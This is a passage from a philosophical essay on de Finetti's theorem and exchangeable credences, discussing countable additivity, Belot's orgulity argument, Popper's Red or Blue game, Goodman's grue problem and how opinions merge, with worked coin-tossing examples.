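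The worry applies to real processes as well as imaginary machines. Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson (2023), in *Towards a Strictly Frequentist Theory of Imprecise Probability*, point to experimental evidence that some frequencies fail to stabilise even over very long periods of observation. They call the assumption that frequencies converge "a matter of faith", because no finite amount of data could refute it. They would describe the doubling pattern by the set of all probabilities of heads from 1/3 to 2/3, since its frequency keeps returning to every value in that range.

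De Finetti doesn't have to show that the facts entitle Enzo to his certainty, because on de Finetti's view no credence needs to be justified in that way. But Enzo said only that the order of the tosses doesn't matter to him, and it is odd if that makes him certain of how an endless series of tosses would behave.

### Spielman: certain of randomness

In a 1976 companion to his *Physical probability and Bayesian statistics* (1977), the philosopher Stephen Spielman argued that someone whose beliefs are exchangeable is certain that the frequency settles, and also that the sequence is random in von Mises's sense.

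Von Mises called a random sequence a *Kollektiv*. According to *Roots of Randomness*, its frequencies must approach limits, and the limits must stay the same in any subsequence that we select by an admissible rule. An admissible rule, such as "include every toss that follows a head", determines whether to include a toss without using that toss's result. The sequence HTHTHT… has a limiting frequency of 1/2, but this rule selects only tails, so the sequence is not a Kollektiv. Von Mises thought of such rules as gambling systems, and of a random sequence as one that no system can beat.

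Suppose the tosses are i.i.d. with probability θ of heads. A rule that selects tosses using only earlier results can't favour heads or tails, so the selected tosses are also i.i.d. with probability θ. If there are infinitely many of them, their frequency of heads approaches θ with probability 1. This holds for every θ, so it holds for Enzo's mixture too.

The result covers any countable list of rules, such as all those a computer program could follow. Each rule fails with probability zero, so by countable additivity the probability that at least one of them fails is also zero. Vovk's result about infinite sequences points to the same conclusion. But the result can't cover every conceivable rule, because for any sequence with infinitely many heads and infinitely many tails, some rule picks out only the places where heads fall.

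For a frequentist like von Mises, an objective probability is the limiting frequency in a random sequence. So Enzo, who says there are no objective probabilities, is certain that the coin has an objective probability in von Mises's sense, though he doesn't know its value.

A subjectivist can accept this and decline to call the limit a probability. De Finetti never denied that there are facts about outcomes, and a limiting frequency, if it exists, is one of them. His quarrel with von Mises then looks largely verbal, which is awkward because he compared belief in objective probability to belief in witches. Believers in propensities gain less from Spielman's argument. Enzo is equally certain that draws from a Pólya urn form a Kollektiv, although the chance of drawing white changes at every draw.

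### Jeffrey: processes that stop

Jeffrey's *Mises redux* (1977) denies that the limit is a physical fact. Mathematicians had struggled for decades to define von Mises's random sequences precisely, and after Martin-Löf succeeded, some of them concluded that probability finally had a clear physical meaning. Jeffrey thought the technical problem had been a distraction. A process such as coin tossing does not go on forever, so it has no endless sequence of outputs. He called it "a metaphysical conceit" to identify the process with the sequence it *would* produce if it ran forever.

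If Jeffrey is right, Spielman's argument doesn't show that Enzo believes in a physical probability. If somebody will toss a coin only a thousand times, Enzo is at most certain of what would happen if the tosses continued, and nothing about the actual coin makes that belief true or false.

But Jeffrey's argument also raises a problem for the subjectivist, since Skyrms explains chance as credence conditional on a limiting frequency. If there is no fact about the limit, Enzo's uncertainty about θ is not uncertainty about anything in the world. Jeffrey's own construction avoids this problem because it needs only finite runs.

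### The lottery and the machine

De Finetti could also deny that one must be certain that the frequency settles, because that certainty depends on countable additivity. The frequency settles if, for every margin of error, there is some toss after which it never again moves by more than that margin. Enzo's credences about finite runs don't by themselves fix his credence that this will happen. Applied to his expected squared differences, Chebyshev's inequality shows that, for any one later toss we name, his credence is below 0.7% that the frequency after that toss will differ by more than 0.05 from the frequency after 10,000 tosses. The version that Cifarelli and Regazzini state covers stretches of later tosses of any finite length. Extending the result from every finite stretch to all later tosses at once requires countable additivity.

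De Finetti rejected countable additivity because it forbids you to give equal credence to every ticket in a lottery with one ticket for each whole number, even if you see no reason to favour any of them. Countable additivity requires the tickets' probabilities to sum to 1, but equal probabilities sum to infinity if they are positive and to zero if they are zero. It even requires you to be 99% sure that the winning number is below some particular number. With finite additivity alone, you can give each ticket credence zero and still be certain that one of them will win. Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, reports that de Finetti thought it plainly wrong to rule out such credences.

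The lottery also provides a way to disagree with Enzo. Dora thinks that the coin will behave just as Enzo expects until some toss N, after which the doubling machine will secretly take over. She treats N as the winning number in de Finetti's lottery, so her credence that the machine takes over within any given finite number of tosses is zero. She therefore has exactly Enzo's credences about any finite run of tosses. These credences are exchangeable, have the same μ, and lead to the same bets. But Dora is certain that the frequency will never settle, because she is certain that the machine will eventually take over.

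Finite additivity permits her credences. She could also give the takeover a credence of 30%, or any other number, without changing any of her bets on finite runs. So if credences need only be finitely additive, de Finetti's premises allow Enzo to have any credence that the frequency settles, and Spielman's argument fails.

### Infinitely many bets

Dora does seem to be open to a sure loss against bookmakers. For each number n, her credence that the machine takes over after toss n is zero, so she thinks it fair to give away a ticket that pays a dollar if it does. If she gives away one ticket for every n, then by her own account exactly one will pay, and she is certain to lose a dollar. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach in 1993, and Jon Williamson in 1999, defended countable additivity with arguments of this kind. If sure losses show that credences must add up over two or three possibilities, they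 should show the same for infinitely many.

Dora can safely give away any finite number of her tickets, since she is certain that none of them will pay. She is guaranteed a loss only if she gives away infinitely many. According to *Beyond finite additivity*, de Finetti thought that the argument begged the question by assuming that anyone who accepts each of infinitely many bets must accept them all together. He called credences coherent if no *finite* set of bets guarantees a loss.

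He had good reason to be suspicious of infinite packages of bets. Vann McGee, and later Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, constructed packages that seem to guarantee a loss even to people who obey countable additivity. In a simple example, you toss a fair coin until it first lands heads. On bet 1, you lose $1 if this happens on toss 1 and win $2 if it happens on toss 2. On bet 2, you lose $3 if it happens on toss 2 and win $6 if it happens on toss 3. On bet 3, you lose $7 if it happens on toss 3 and win $14 if it happens on toss 4, and so on. Each bet is fair, but if you take them all, you lose a dollar no matter when the first head comes. If it comes on toss 3, you win $6 on bet 2 and lose $7 on bet 3.

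A defender of Williamson could reply that these stakes grow without limit, whereas Dora's tickets never cost her more than a dollar in total, and could count only packages like hers, whose total cost is limited. That restriction seems reasonable, but de Finetti would still ask why anyone must accept the package. He would also ask who would pay out on Dora's tickets, since nobody watching the coin could ever tell when the machine had taken over.

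Howson, who once defended the betting argument, holds in his later paper that other arguments for countable additivity also fail without extra assumptions. Savage's derivation of credences from preferences yields countable additivity only if continuity is assumed, and arguments that credences should be as accurate as possible appear to need extra assumptions too.

But giving up countable additivity leads to a paradox, found by the mathematician Lester Dubins, that needs no infinite package of bets. Somebody tosses a fair coin to decide how to pick a whole number. If it lands heads, she picks 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. If it lands tails, she uses de Finetti's lottery. Your credence in heads is 1/2. She then tells you the number, say 17. That number had a small positive probability if the coin landed heads and probability zero if it landed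 tails, so you become certain of heads. Any other number would have had the same effect, so you know in advance that learning the number will make you certain of heads, yet your credence in heads is still 1/2 before you learn it.

Howson takes this paradox seriously but points out that a much weaker rule than countable additivity would block it. *Countable additivity and the de Finetti lottery* proposes instead that we drop countable additivity for the lottery but keep it in most applications. This compromise doesn't settle Dora's case, because coin tossing looks like an ordinary application but her opinion about it includes a lottery.

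### Belot: certain of success

In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" means pride), Belot (2013) argues that certainty of this kind counts against Bayesianism. He needs a way to classify sets of sequences as large or small without using anyone's probabilities, and he takes one from topology.

A set of endless sequences is nowhere dense if every finite run of results can be extended to a longer finite run that no sequence in the set begins with. A set is meagre if it is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. Belot calls a property typical if the sequences that lack it form a meagre set.

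Meagre sets can be described by a game in which two players take turns adding a finite run of heads and tails to a growing sequence. A set is meagre if and only if the second player has a strategy that keeps the finished sequence out of it, whatever the first player does. She has such a strategy for the set of sequences whose frequency settles. If there are n tosses when her turn comes, she adds 9n heads, which brings the frequency of heads to at least 90%, and then 90n tails, which brings it down to at most 10%. Doing this on every turn prevents the frequency from settling. The set of sequences whose frequency settles is therefore meagre, so the frequency does not settle in typical sequences, although Enzo is certain that it will.

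Belot treats the coin as an easy case because he supposes that it has some chance θ of landing heads. Whatever the true θ is, someone with Enzo's uniform weights will converge on it with chance 1. De Finetti can't rely on this result, because it requires a true θ. Without one, the possible truths are just the infinite sequences of heads and tails, and the coin becomes a hard case.

One of Belot's hard cases is deciding whether a sequence is periodic, meaning that it repeats the same block forever. Consider a Bayesian for whom, whatever data she has seen, some further data would raise her credence in "periodic" to at least 1/2 and other data would lower it below 1/2. An adversary can show her a repeating pattern until her credence reaches 1/2, break the pattern until it falls below 1/2, and keep alternating forever. Belot proves that typical sequences make her change her mind endlessly in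 this way, although she gives them credence zero.

Another problem affects every Bayesian forecaster, open-minded or not. Suppose Enzo announces his credence in heads before each toss, and a machine uses Putnam's trick against him, setting each outcome according to what he announces. His announcements are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, and the tosses are THTHTH…. The frequency settles at 1/2, as he expected, but the coin lands tails every time he says 1/2 and heads every time he says a little less. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that Bayesian forecasters are certain this won't happen to them, but Belot shows that typical sequences defeat any forecaster in roughly this way.

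Belot objects that Bayesians aren't allowed to admit that their method might fail. He doesn't blame them for failing on typical sequences, since plenty of methods do. On the Bayesian view, someone who likes a particular prior but thinks the actual sequence could be one on which it fails has incoherent beliefs.

The paper also shows that, for any meagre set, typical countably additive credences give that set probability zero. The sequences of tosses in which the frequency settles form a meagre set, so typical credences give probability one to the frequency *never* settling. Enzo's certainty that it will settle therefore depends on exchangeability, which is his own opinion about the coin, as well as on countable additivity.

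### Which premise to deny

Many Bayesians will deny that we should base our expectations on topology. As Belot explains, we can split the numbers from 0 to 1 into two parts, one meagre and the other with a total length of zero, so each part is negligible by one standard and overwhelmingly large by the other. In the game, typical sequences come from a player who is trying to upset the frequency, but coin tosses aren't chosen to upset it. This seems a good reason for Enzo to think that the frequency will probably settle, but a weaker reason for him to be certain that it will.

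*Pride and Probability* questions how widespread the problem is. It identifies several classes of question for which Bayesians converge to the truth on typical sequences, but also shows that every sufficiently complex class contains questions for which they don't. Whether the coin will ever land tails is a question for which they do. Enzo can fail to converge to the truth about it only if every toss lands heads, and the set containing only that sequence is meagre.

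Other Bayesians hold that a theorem about the limit is a convenient summary of what happens after a very large but finite number of observations, and that we should not take the infinite case at face value. Enzo can then say he is over 99% confident that the frequency after 10,000 tosses will be within 0.05 of the frequency after a million. That claim is modest enough to answer the charge of pride fairly well, but this view treats his certainty about the limit as a by-product of the mathematics rather than something he believes.

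Adam Elga replied in 2016 by denying countable additivity. If a Bayesian's probabilities need only be finitely additive, she may think she could fail, as Dora's case suggests. Nielsen and Stewart (2019) develop this reply in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*. They compare Belot's complaint with de Finetti's about the lottery, since both are directed at a rule that forbids a reasonable-looking opinion.

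*Deceptive Credences* (2020) answers that the credences Elga, Nielsen and Stewart recommend are deceptive rather than modest. In an extreme case of deception, evidence brings a person ever closer to certainty about something false. In Dubins's paradox this happens in a single step, because hearing the number makes you certain that the coin landed heads even if it landed tails. Dora can avoid being deceived by giving the takeover a credence of 50%, but then her credence will stay at 50% however long she watches, because both hypotheses give every finite run the same probability.

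No series of tosses could decide between Enzo and Dora. De Finetti could say that this makes their disagreement empty, and that exchangeability commits nobody to an opinion about limits. He would then have to stop describing μ as Enzo's credence about a limiting frequency and speak only of very long runs. A subjectivist who wants to keep the limiting frequency needs an argument for countable additivity that doesn't rely on infinite packages of bets. Dubins's paradox is the most promising basis for one, since it involves learning just one number. But a rule much weaker than countable additivity already blocks that paradox, so someone would have to show that a rule of about that strength also excludes Dora's credences.

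## Where the judgment of exchangeability comes from

If you asked Enzo why the order of the tosses doesn't matter to him, he would probably say that the same coin is tossed the same way each time, so its chance of heads never changes. But if that is his reason, he believed in chance before he had exchangeable credences. De Finetti's argument would then be circular, because it would derive chance from a belief that already depends on the idea of chance.

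Gillies's objection that exchangeability presupposes objective independence is a version of this charge. In *The subjective theory*, he considers a perfectly balanced die that has landed on each face about equally often, so that its probability of landing on five looks like an objective fact. Ramsey was willing to call some probabilities objective, but de Finetti was not, so he had to explain the die using exchangeability. Gillies illustrates his objection with a game that Popper had also used against subjectivists.

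### Red or Blue

Popper (1983), in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, describes a gambler who plays on credit, winning or losing a shilling on each toss of a fair coin. After each toss, the result is Red if he is in debt and Blue if he is not.

If the first result is Blue, the gambler is a shilling ahead and can't be in debt after the next toss, so the second result is certain to be Blue. If the first result is Red, the second is equally likely to be either colour. Red followed by Blue therefore has probability 1/4, while Blue followed by Red has probability zero. Exchangeable credences would give the two orders the same probability.

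Both colours have a probability of about 1/2, but one of them usually gets far ahead. Popper imagines tossing the coin every second for a year. One colour will then more likely than not lead the other by more than eight months.

Suppose Enzo sees only the colours, treats them as exchangeable, and starts with uniform weights. After 100,000 Reds and 10 Blues, his credence in Blue is 11/100,012, so he would offer odds of about 9,000 to 1 against it. But if the latest result was Blue, the gambler is out of debt, and the probability of another Blue is at least 1/2. Enzo is also certain that the frequency of Blue will settle, but with probability 1 it will keep returning to values near 0 and near 1 forever.

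Popper concluded that we should predict from observed frequencies only if we have good reason to think the trials are independent. If a card game produced strange frequencies, for example, we would first suspect the shuffling. He thought subjectivists couldn't even state the condition that trials are independent. For them, independence means that earlier results are irrelevant to later ones, so anyone who judged the trials independent couldn't learn from the earlier results.

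This last argument fails against de Finetti, because Enzo treats tosses as independent *given* θ and still learns from them. Popper was also wrong to claim that a subjectivist must regard the colours in the same way as the coin tosses. A subjectivist who knows the rules gives Red then Blue a credence of 1/4 and Blue then Red a credence of zero, so her credences about the colours are not exchangeable. She can still treat whole games of the same length as exchangeable if each starts with an empty account. Popper himself said that repeating the experiment means starting the game again.

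Gillies's objection still applies to an observer who doesn't know the rules. A million tosses of a fair coin switch between heads and tails about 500,000 times, whereas in a million rounds of Red or Blue the colour changes only about 800 times on average. Enzo could count the changes, but the count would not affect his predictions, because exchangeable credences don't depend on order. Marta, who keeps track of which colour follows which, would soon learn that the colour rarely changes. Just after a change, she would still misjudge the probability of another, because it depends on the gambler's balance.

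However, a believer in chance can make Enzo's mistake too. If she is certain that the colours are i.i.d. with an unknown chance, and spreads her confidence evenly over its possible values, she will make exactly his predictions. She can avoid the mistake only by allowing for dependence between the trials, and a subjectivist can do that too. The game therefore shows that it is dangerous to be certain of exchangeability, but one can avoid the danger without believing in chance.

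### Judging that trials are alike

Subjectivists can answer the circularity charge by giving a different reason for the symmetry. Enzo knows that the same person is tossing the same coin each time and that nobody has stuck gum to it. He knows of nothing that connects how a toss lands with its place in the series. These are opinions about the circumstances of the tosses, not about chance. According to *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, de Finetti thought that a judgment of exchangeability presupposes knowledge of the situation and does not arise from a lack of it.

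Ignorance would be a poor basis for a judgment of exchangeability. Zabell recounts how earlier writers tried to derive equal probabilities from a lack of information. John Maynard Keynes illustrated the problem by asking whether, for people who know no Arabic, every statement in Arabic is as likely to be true as false. Johannes von Kries proposed that equal probabilities should instead rest on knowledge about the alternatives that favours none of them. Zabell thinks the only satisfactory rule is that alternatives are equally probable when we judge them to be so.

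Knowledge can also count against exchangeability, as it does with sunrises. Most people have a very small credence that the sun will rise tomorrow but not the day after. As Zabell points out, their credence that it will fail to rise tomorrow but rise the day after is much smaller. This is presumably because anything able to stop the sun from rising would be unlikely to let it rise again a day later. A person can hold this opinion about causes without thinking that sunrises have chances.

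Judging that trials are alike also means deciding which differences to ignore. Popper's example is a life insurance company that asks about age and health but not about horoscopes, reading habits or yogurt. Every applicant is unique in some respect, so the company can use statistics only if it groups applicants. A subjectivist would say that the company treats applicants of the same age and health as exchangeable, and that it may divide the group if it learns that another difference matters.

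This seems a good answer to the charge of circularity, but it shows that Enzo's opinions about outcomes depend on his opinions about what affects a coin. The sunrise case seems to count against a realist's suspicion that these other opinions are really about chance, since there we can state the causal opinion without mentioning chance.

*Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) argues that de Finetti's approach has the merit of exposing the assumptions behind conclusions that look objective, so that people can question those assumptions. But exchangeability is a stronger assumption than most people would accept, even for a coin.

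### The alternating coin

Suppose a coin alternates between heads and tails for 100 tosses, starting with heads. Enzo has seen 50 heads and 50 tails, so his credence in heads on the next toss is 51/102, or 1/2, the same as at the start. Most people would confidently expect heads because the tosses have alternated so far.

Enzo's betting rates already commit him to a response to the pattern, so he can't withdraw his judgment of exchangeability when he notices it without exposing himself to a loss. Before the first toss, he will sell for 50 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if toss 101 lands heads, with the sale called off unless the first 100 tosses alternate. If he plans to raise his rate to 99 cents when they do alternate, a bookmaker can buy the ticket for 50 cents before the first toss and sell it back to him for 99 cents after the hundredth.

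De Finetti let people revise careless opinions, so Enzo might say that he never seriously considered the alternating pattern and called the tosses exchangeable only as an approximation. His real credences would then have been more like Vera's. She gives 1% credence to the coin alternating forever, starting with heads, and distributes the other 99% as Enzo does.

After 20 alternating tosses, we can work out her new credence in the pattern by Bayes' rule. The pattern makes those results certain. Enzo's credence in any particular sequence of ten heads and ten tails is

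10! × 10!/21! = 1/3,879,876.

Vera's odds for the pattern started at 1 to 99, and the tosses multiply them by 3,879,876:

(1/99) × 3,879,876 ≈ 39,191.

She now thinks the pattern is about 39,000 times as probable as the alternative. The table shows how quickly she gets there.

| Alternating tosses seen | Enzo's initial credence in that run | Vera's odds for the pattern | Vera's credence in heads next | Enzo's credence in heads next |
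|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/30 | 0.3 to 1 | 0.616 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 1/140 | 1.4 to 1 | 0.793 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1/2,772 | 28 to 1 | 0.983 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 1/3,879,876 | 39,191 to 1 | 0.99999 | 0.5 |

Even if Vera had started with a credence of one in a million in the pattern, 20 tosses would have brought her odds to nearly 4 to 1 in its favour. Enzo can't come to favour the pattern as she does, because he gave it a credence of zero.

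Vera's caution does her little harm if the coin is ordinary. She is more than 80% confident that the pattern will break within the first two tosses, and once it does, her credences are exactly what Enzo's would be. So people need not start with exchangeable credences, but can arrive at them by seeing results that rule out the patterns they had considered.

### Schwarz: rational priors have no symmetry

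Schwarz thinks that everyone should start out more like Vera than Enzo. He compares 20 alternating tosses with THHTHTHHTTTHHTTHTHHT, which also contains ten heads. He thinks the alternating run is more likely to continue with heads than tails, while the other could go either way. Nobody with exchangeable credences can agree, because they must give the two runs the same credence, and must also give the same credence to the two runs of 21 tosses made by adding heads to each. They must therefore think heads equally likely after either run.

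Skyrms and Jeffrey would offer a weaker symmetry, such as Marta's. Schwarz replies that a rational person's credences should have none of these symmetries. Before the first toss, he is unsure whether the results will come from a stable chance process, a deterministic pattern, or a process in which each outcome depends on the one before. He thinks any rational credence should mix such possibilities, and that the mixture will have no interesting symmetry.

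Alternation alone doesn't establish this, because Marta handles it well. If she starts with uniform weights, her credence in heads after 20 alternating tosses is 10/11. Schwarz's other example, a pattern based on the prime numbers, is better. Suppose you give some positive credence c to heads falling on exactly the prime-numbered tosses. If shifting the whole series in time doesn't affect your credences, you must also give at least c to the sequence you get by dropping the pattern's first toss, to the one you get by dropping its first two, and so on. These sequences are all different, so your credences would eventually add up to more than 1. Even this weak symmetry therefore requires you to be certain from the start that the prime pattern won't occur.

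In *De Finetti's Gambit*, Schwarz compares exchangeable credences with a prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Solomonoff's prior gives a sequence the probability that a computer program's output begins with that sequence, if each bit of the program is chosen by tossing a fair coin. Short programs are much more likely to come up than long ones, so the prior favours sequences with simple patterns. A short program can print 1,000 alternating tosses, but most arrangements of 500 heads and 500 tails need a program nearly 1,000 bits long. Schwarz finds the prior attractive as an objective starting point, and notes that it almost never gives two sequences of the same length the same probability.

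### Setting the patterns aside

As a repair, Schwarz suggests first listing the patterned sequences that a person takes seriously, such as endless alternation or endless repetition of two heads followed by a tail. Although her overall credences may have no symmetry, her credences *given that the sequence is not on the list* may still be a mixture of i.i.d. distributions. We can then describe her as undecided between various patterns and various chances of heads.

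Vera is a simple example. Given that the coin will not alternate forever, her credences match Enzo's. Schwarz thinks that credences of this kind are not quite exchangeable, because they rule out patterned sequences but not their rearrangements. But Enzo already gave endless alternation a credence of zero, so excluding it does not change his credences. Given that the alternation fails at some point, Vera has the same credence in 20 alternating tosses as in any other arrangement of ten heads and ten tails, because the pattern might break later.

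Schwarz assumes that the list is finite but suspects that this isn't necessary. Countable additivity makes the assumption unnecessary, at least for someone like Vera. Enzo gives credence zero to each endless sequence, so he also gives credence zero to any countable list of them. The list could even contain every sequence that a computer program can print. But if someone gave each of those sequences positive credence, then by Putnam's argument no program could calculate her overall credences.

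The same approach works for someone who also takes Marta's hypotheses seriously. An i.i.d. series is a Markov chain in which the chance of heads is the same after a head as after a tail. Uniform weights over pairs of transition chances give this case zero total weight, so Schwarz recommends giving it a separate share of the credence.

The repair does not bring back the circularity. Schwarz mentions a "stable chance process" when he describes his own uncertainty, but a subjectivist can identify the patterns by listing sequences of heads and tails, without mentioning chance. The theorem then applies to the rest of the person's credences. This makes de Finetti's claim more modest, since the derived chances are now only some of the hypotheses the person considers.

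### Limited memory

Schwarz also suggests that people have symmetric credences because keeping a separate credence for every possible sequence would take too much memory and computation. There are 2^50, or about 1.1 quadrillion, possible sequences of 50 tosses. At eight bytes each, storing the credences would take about nine million gigabytes, and updating them all after each toss would be far too slow.

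Exchangeable credences about the same tosses can be specified with only 51 numbers, one for each possible number of heads. Enzo needs only two, because his weights always form a beta distribution. He starts with the numbers 1 and 1, adds 1 to the first after each head, and adds 1 to the second after each tail. His credence in heads is the first number divided by their sum, which is Laplace's rule again.

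Schwarz conjectures that our brains do something like this. If so, we have symmetric credences because our memory and computing power are limited, whether or not an ideally rational being would have such credences. We couldn't use Solomonoff's prior in any case, since no computer can calculate it.

This would partly vindicate the circularity charge. If the brain stores opinions about coin tosses as weights over θ, then people have something like beliefs about chance first, and their exchangeable credences result from those beliefs. Schwarz accepts this, and says we don't need de Finetti's theorem in that case to see where credences about chance come from. But this doesn't require real chances, because θ could just be a convenient way to store information.

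The conjecture explains why our credences have some simple structure, but it is less clear why they should be exchangeable. Limited memory rules out most possible credences about 50 tosses but leaves many that depend on order. Vera needs to store only one more number than Enzo, her credence in the pattern, and Marta needs only four numbers and the latest result.

### Hume's problem

Hume asked what reason we have to expect the future to resemble the past. We can't answer that it always has, because that assumes past experience is a guide to the future, which is what we were trying to show. Zabell thinks Thomas Bayes may have worked out his theorem partly in response to Hume. Hume restated the problem in 1748, and a notebook shows Bayes had proved one of his rules by the end of 1749.

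Zabell calls de Finetti's solution "a coherence explanation of induction". If Enzo's credences about past and future tosses are exchangeable, and his weights don't rule out the observed frequency, he must come to expect future frequencies close to those he has seen. If he saw 700 heads in 1,000 tosses and then expected 30% heads from the next 1,000, he would contradict his own conditional credences.

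Exchangeability also makes Hume's question more precise. Philosophers had long tried to say how the future must resemble the past for induction to work. John Stuart Mill wrote of the uniformity of nature, and Keynes of a principle of limited variety. Zabell credits W. E. Johnson with seeing that exchangeability could replace these vague principles with a mathematical one.

Critics of de Finetti's solution to Hume's problem can ask why anybody should judge past and future tosses to be exchangeable. Zabell leaves out this objection when he says that they must either object to the idea of numerical credences or say that Hume's problem is badly posed. A sceptic who treats tomorrow's tosses as unrelated to today's is coherent, and so is Irene, who learns nothing from the tosses. De Finetti's theorem shows what follows from treating past and future alike, which is an advance on Hume, but it gives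 the sceptic no reason to treat them alike.

### Goodman's problem

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the further difficulty that past and future can look alike under one description but not under another. Popper similarly noticed that if we write "2" for each pair "01", the alternating sequence 010101… becomes 222…, which looks completely uniform.

Goodman's example was the invented colour "grue", but we can make the same point with coins. Say that a toss lands *hails* if it is one of the first 100 tosses and lands heads, or a later toss and lands tails. Otherwise it lands *teads*. Gus has exchangeable credences about hails and teads, with uniform weights. After 100 heads in a row, he has seen 100 hails, so he has credence 101/102 that toss 101 will land hails, which for that toss means tails. Enzo, who has seen the same tosses, has credence 101/102 that it will land heads.

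Gus's and Enzo's beliefs are both coherent, and de Finetti's theorem applies to both. Gus reasons as if the coin had an unknown chance of landing hails, and he learns about that chance from the frequency of hails. If Enzo complains that "hails" changes its meaning after toss 100, Gus can define "heads" as hails on the first 100 tosses and teads afterwards, and make the same complaint about "heads".

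A person can have credences that are exchangeable under both descriptions, and so avoid the choice, only if she learns nothing from the tosses. She would need the same credence in hails on toss 1 as on toss 101, so her credences in heads and tails would both have to be 1/2. She would also need the same credence in hails on both tosses 1 and 2, which means two heads, as in hails on both tosses 1 and 101, which means a head and then a tail. Each would therefore get a credence of 1/4. Seeing a head would then leave her credence in another head at 1/2, and by de Finetti's Bologna result her credences would have to be exactly like Irene's.

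Goodman called a description projectible if it is suitable for predicting new cases from old ones. Schwarz cites Skyrms's 1994 paper "Bayesian Projectibility" on how this idea relates to chance. Skyrms replies to Goodman by treating projectibility as a feature of a person's credences. Heads is projectible for Enzo and hails for Gus, because their credences have the right symmetry under those descriptions. Subjectivists don't need to find a logical difference between the two words, since they never claimed that logic alone determines what anyone should expect.

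This explains why Enzo and Gus predict different things, but it doesn't show that Gus is wrong. Solomonoff's prior may not help either, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. A computer that used "hails" as a basic term could print 200 hails with a shorter program than 200 heads. The difference in length is at most about the length of a program that translates between the two languages, but that limit may be too loose to settle what to expect on toss 101.

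Believers in chance face the same choice as Enzo and Gus. If a coin has a constant 0.9 chance of heads, its chance of hails drops from 0.9 to 0.1 after toss 100, so whether the chance stays the same depends on the description. A realist can say that the coin itself doesn't change at that point. But to use this as a reason for expecting heads, she must already have decided which of the coin's features matter and what counts as their staying the same. Enzo has to make the same judgment before he can treat the tosses as exchangeable, so leaving out chance puts him at no disadvantage.

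## Agreement, explanation and quantum physics

Enzo and Gus can watch the same hundred tosses and expect opposite results from the next one. Scientists rarely disagree like this for long. When one laboratory publishes the half-life of an isotope, others repeat the measurement, and physicists end up using nearly the same number. If θ is to play the role of chance in science, subjectivists must explain this agreement, and perhaps also the stable frequencies that scientists agree about.

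### How opinions merge

Olga, like Enzo, has exchangeable credences about a coin, but she strongly expects heads. Her weights form a beta distribution with parameters 20 and 2, while his has 1 and 1, so she starts where Enzo would be after seeing 19 heads and one tail. Ugo also expects heads. He spreads his weight evenly over values of θ from 0.5 to 1 and gives none to lower values. Suppose the coin lands heads 30% of the time. The table shows each person's credence in heads on the next toss.

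| Heads so far | Enzo | Olga | Ugo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet tossed | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 3 in 10 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 30 in 100 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 300 in 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

Olga at first gives values of θ near 0.3 about 29 million times less weight than Enzo does, but a thousand tosses are enough to overcome this. After n tosses, her credence in heads exceeds his by

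20/(n + 22) × (0.95 − Enzo's credence).

After 2,000 tosses the gap is less than 0.01, whatever the results. Ugo never comes to agree with them because he ruled out values below 0.5 at the start, so his weight concentrates just above 0.5.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known theorem on the merging of opinions in 1962. Suppose two people have countably additive credences and update them by conditioning on the same results. Suppose also that the first gives credence zero to every event to which the second gives credence zero. The first is then certain that, as results accumulate, the difference between their credences about the whole future series will shrink towards zero.

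Being certain that something will happen does not guarantee that it will. Ugo gives credence zero to everything to which Enzo gives credence zero, so Ugo is certain that Enzo will come to agree with him. Enzo gives this agreement a probability of only 50%, because he considers the limiting frequency equally likely to fall above or below 0.5. After 300 heads in 1,000 tosses, a result Ugo had thought almost impossible, their credences are still 0.2 apart.

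Agreement about the next toss alone requires less. Two people with exchangeable credences will come to agree about it if the frequency settles and both give some weight to every interval around the limit. If the coin behaves as a fair coin should, Carla and Enzo will both end up with a credence in heads near 1/2, but she will be nearly certain that the limit is exactly 1/2, while he will still give that hypothesis zero credence.

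No fixed number of tosses is enough to bring everyone into agreement. If Olga's numbers were 20,000 and 2,000, her credence in heads would still be 0.88 after 300 heads in 1,000 tosses. People also need to share a symmetry, or at least take each other's seriously, which is why Enzo and Marta will never agree about a coin that alternates.

### Two scientists and a half-life

Schwarz imagines two scientists who have seen the same data about radium-227. One writes in a textbook that its half-life is 42 seconds, and the other writes that it is 42 years. The measured value is about 42 minutes, but suppose the first scientist is right. The second scientist then seems to be objectively wrong, not just in disagreement with the first.

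Subjectivists can treat a half-life much like a coin's θ. Suppose that, for any number of atoms, a woman's credences about their lifetimes depend only on the number of atoms and the sum of their lifetimes. A theorem related to de Finetti's then shows that she reasons as if the atoms had a common but unknown half-life.

The usual evidence would overturn her belief that the half-life is 42 years. Suppose she starts out considering 42 years a billion times more probable than 42 seconds. An atom with the longer half-life has a probability of about one in 46 million of decaying within 42 seconds, compared with one in two for the shorter. If she watches four atoms for 42 seconds and two decay, her odds shift to about 130,000 to 1 in favour of 42 seconds.

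She could keep her opinion only if she gave no weight to half-lives near 42 seconds, or had credences like Gus's, on which the atoms she has seen are a poor guide to the rest. Schwarz calls such priors "very wacky", and they would be irrational given his appeal to a correct prior. Without that appeal, de Finetti can say only that hardly anyone has them.

A realist will say that this misses half of what needs explaining. Physicists agree about radium-227 because its atoms behave regularly. In sample after sample, about half the atoms decay in the same length of time. The obvious explanation is that the nuclei all have the same chance of decaying, whatever anyone believes.

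Vervoort (2026), in *A unified interpretation of probability*, stresses how much evidence there is for such regularity. He points out that scientists check every measured probability as a relative frequency, and can usually make the measurement as precise as they need by adding trials. He compares this to measuring a magnetic field. If a long series of readings of 0.5 tesla suddenly jumps to 0.7, physicists look for a change in the surroundings or a fault in the instrument rather than conclude that there was never a definite field. They would do the same if a frequency failed to settle.

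Vervoort considers the question of why frequencies settle one of the most intriguing in science and philosophy. He holds a revised version of von Mises's view, so he can't easily answer it by citing probabilities. If a probability just is a stable frequency, it can't explain why the frequency is stable. A propensity theorist can answer more easily, because if each nucleus has the same disposition to decay, independently of the others, then by the law of large numbers we should expect a stable frequency.

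### Agreement without stability

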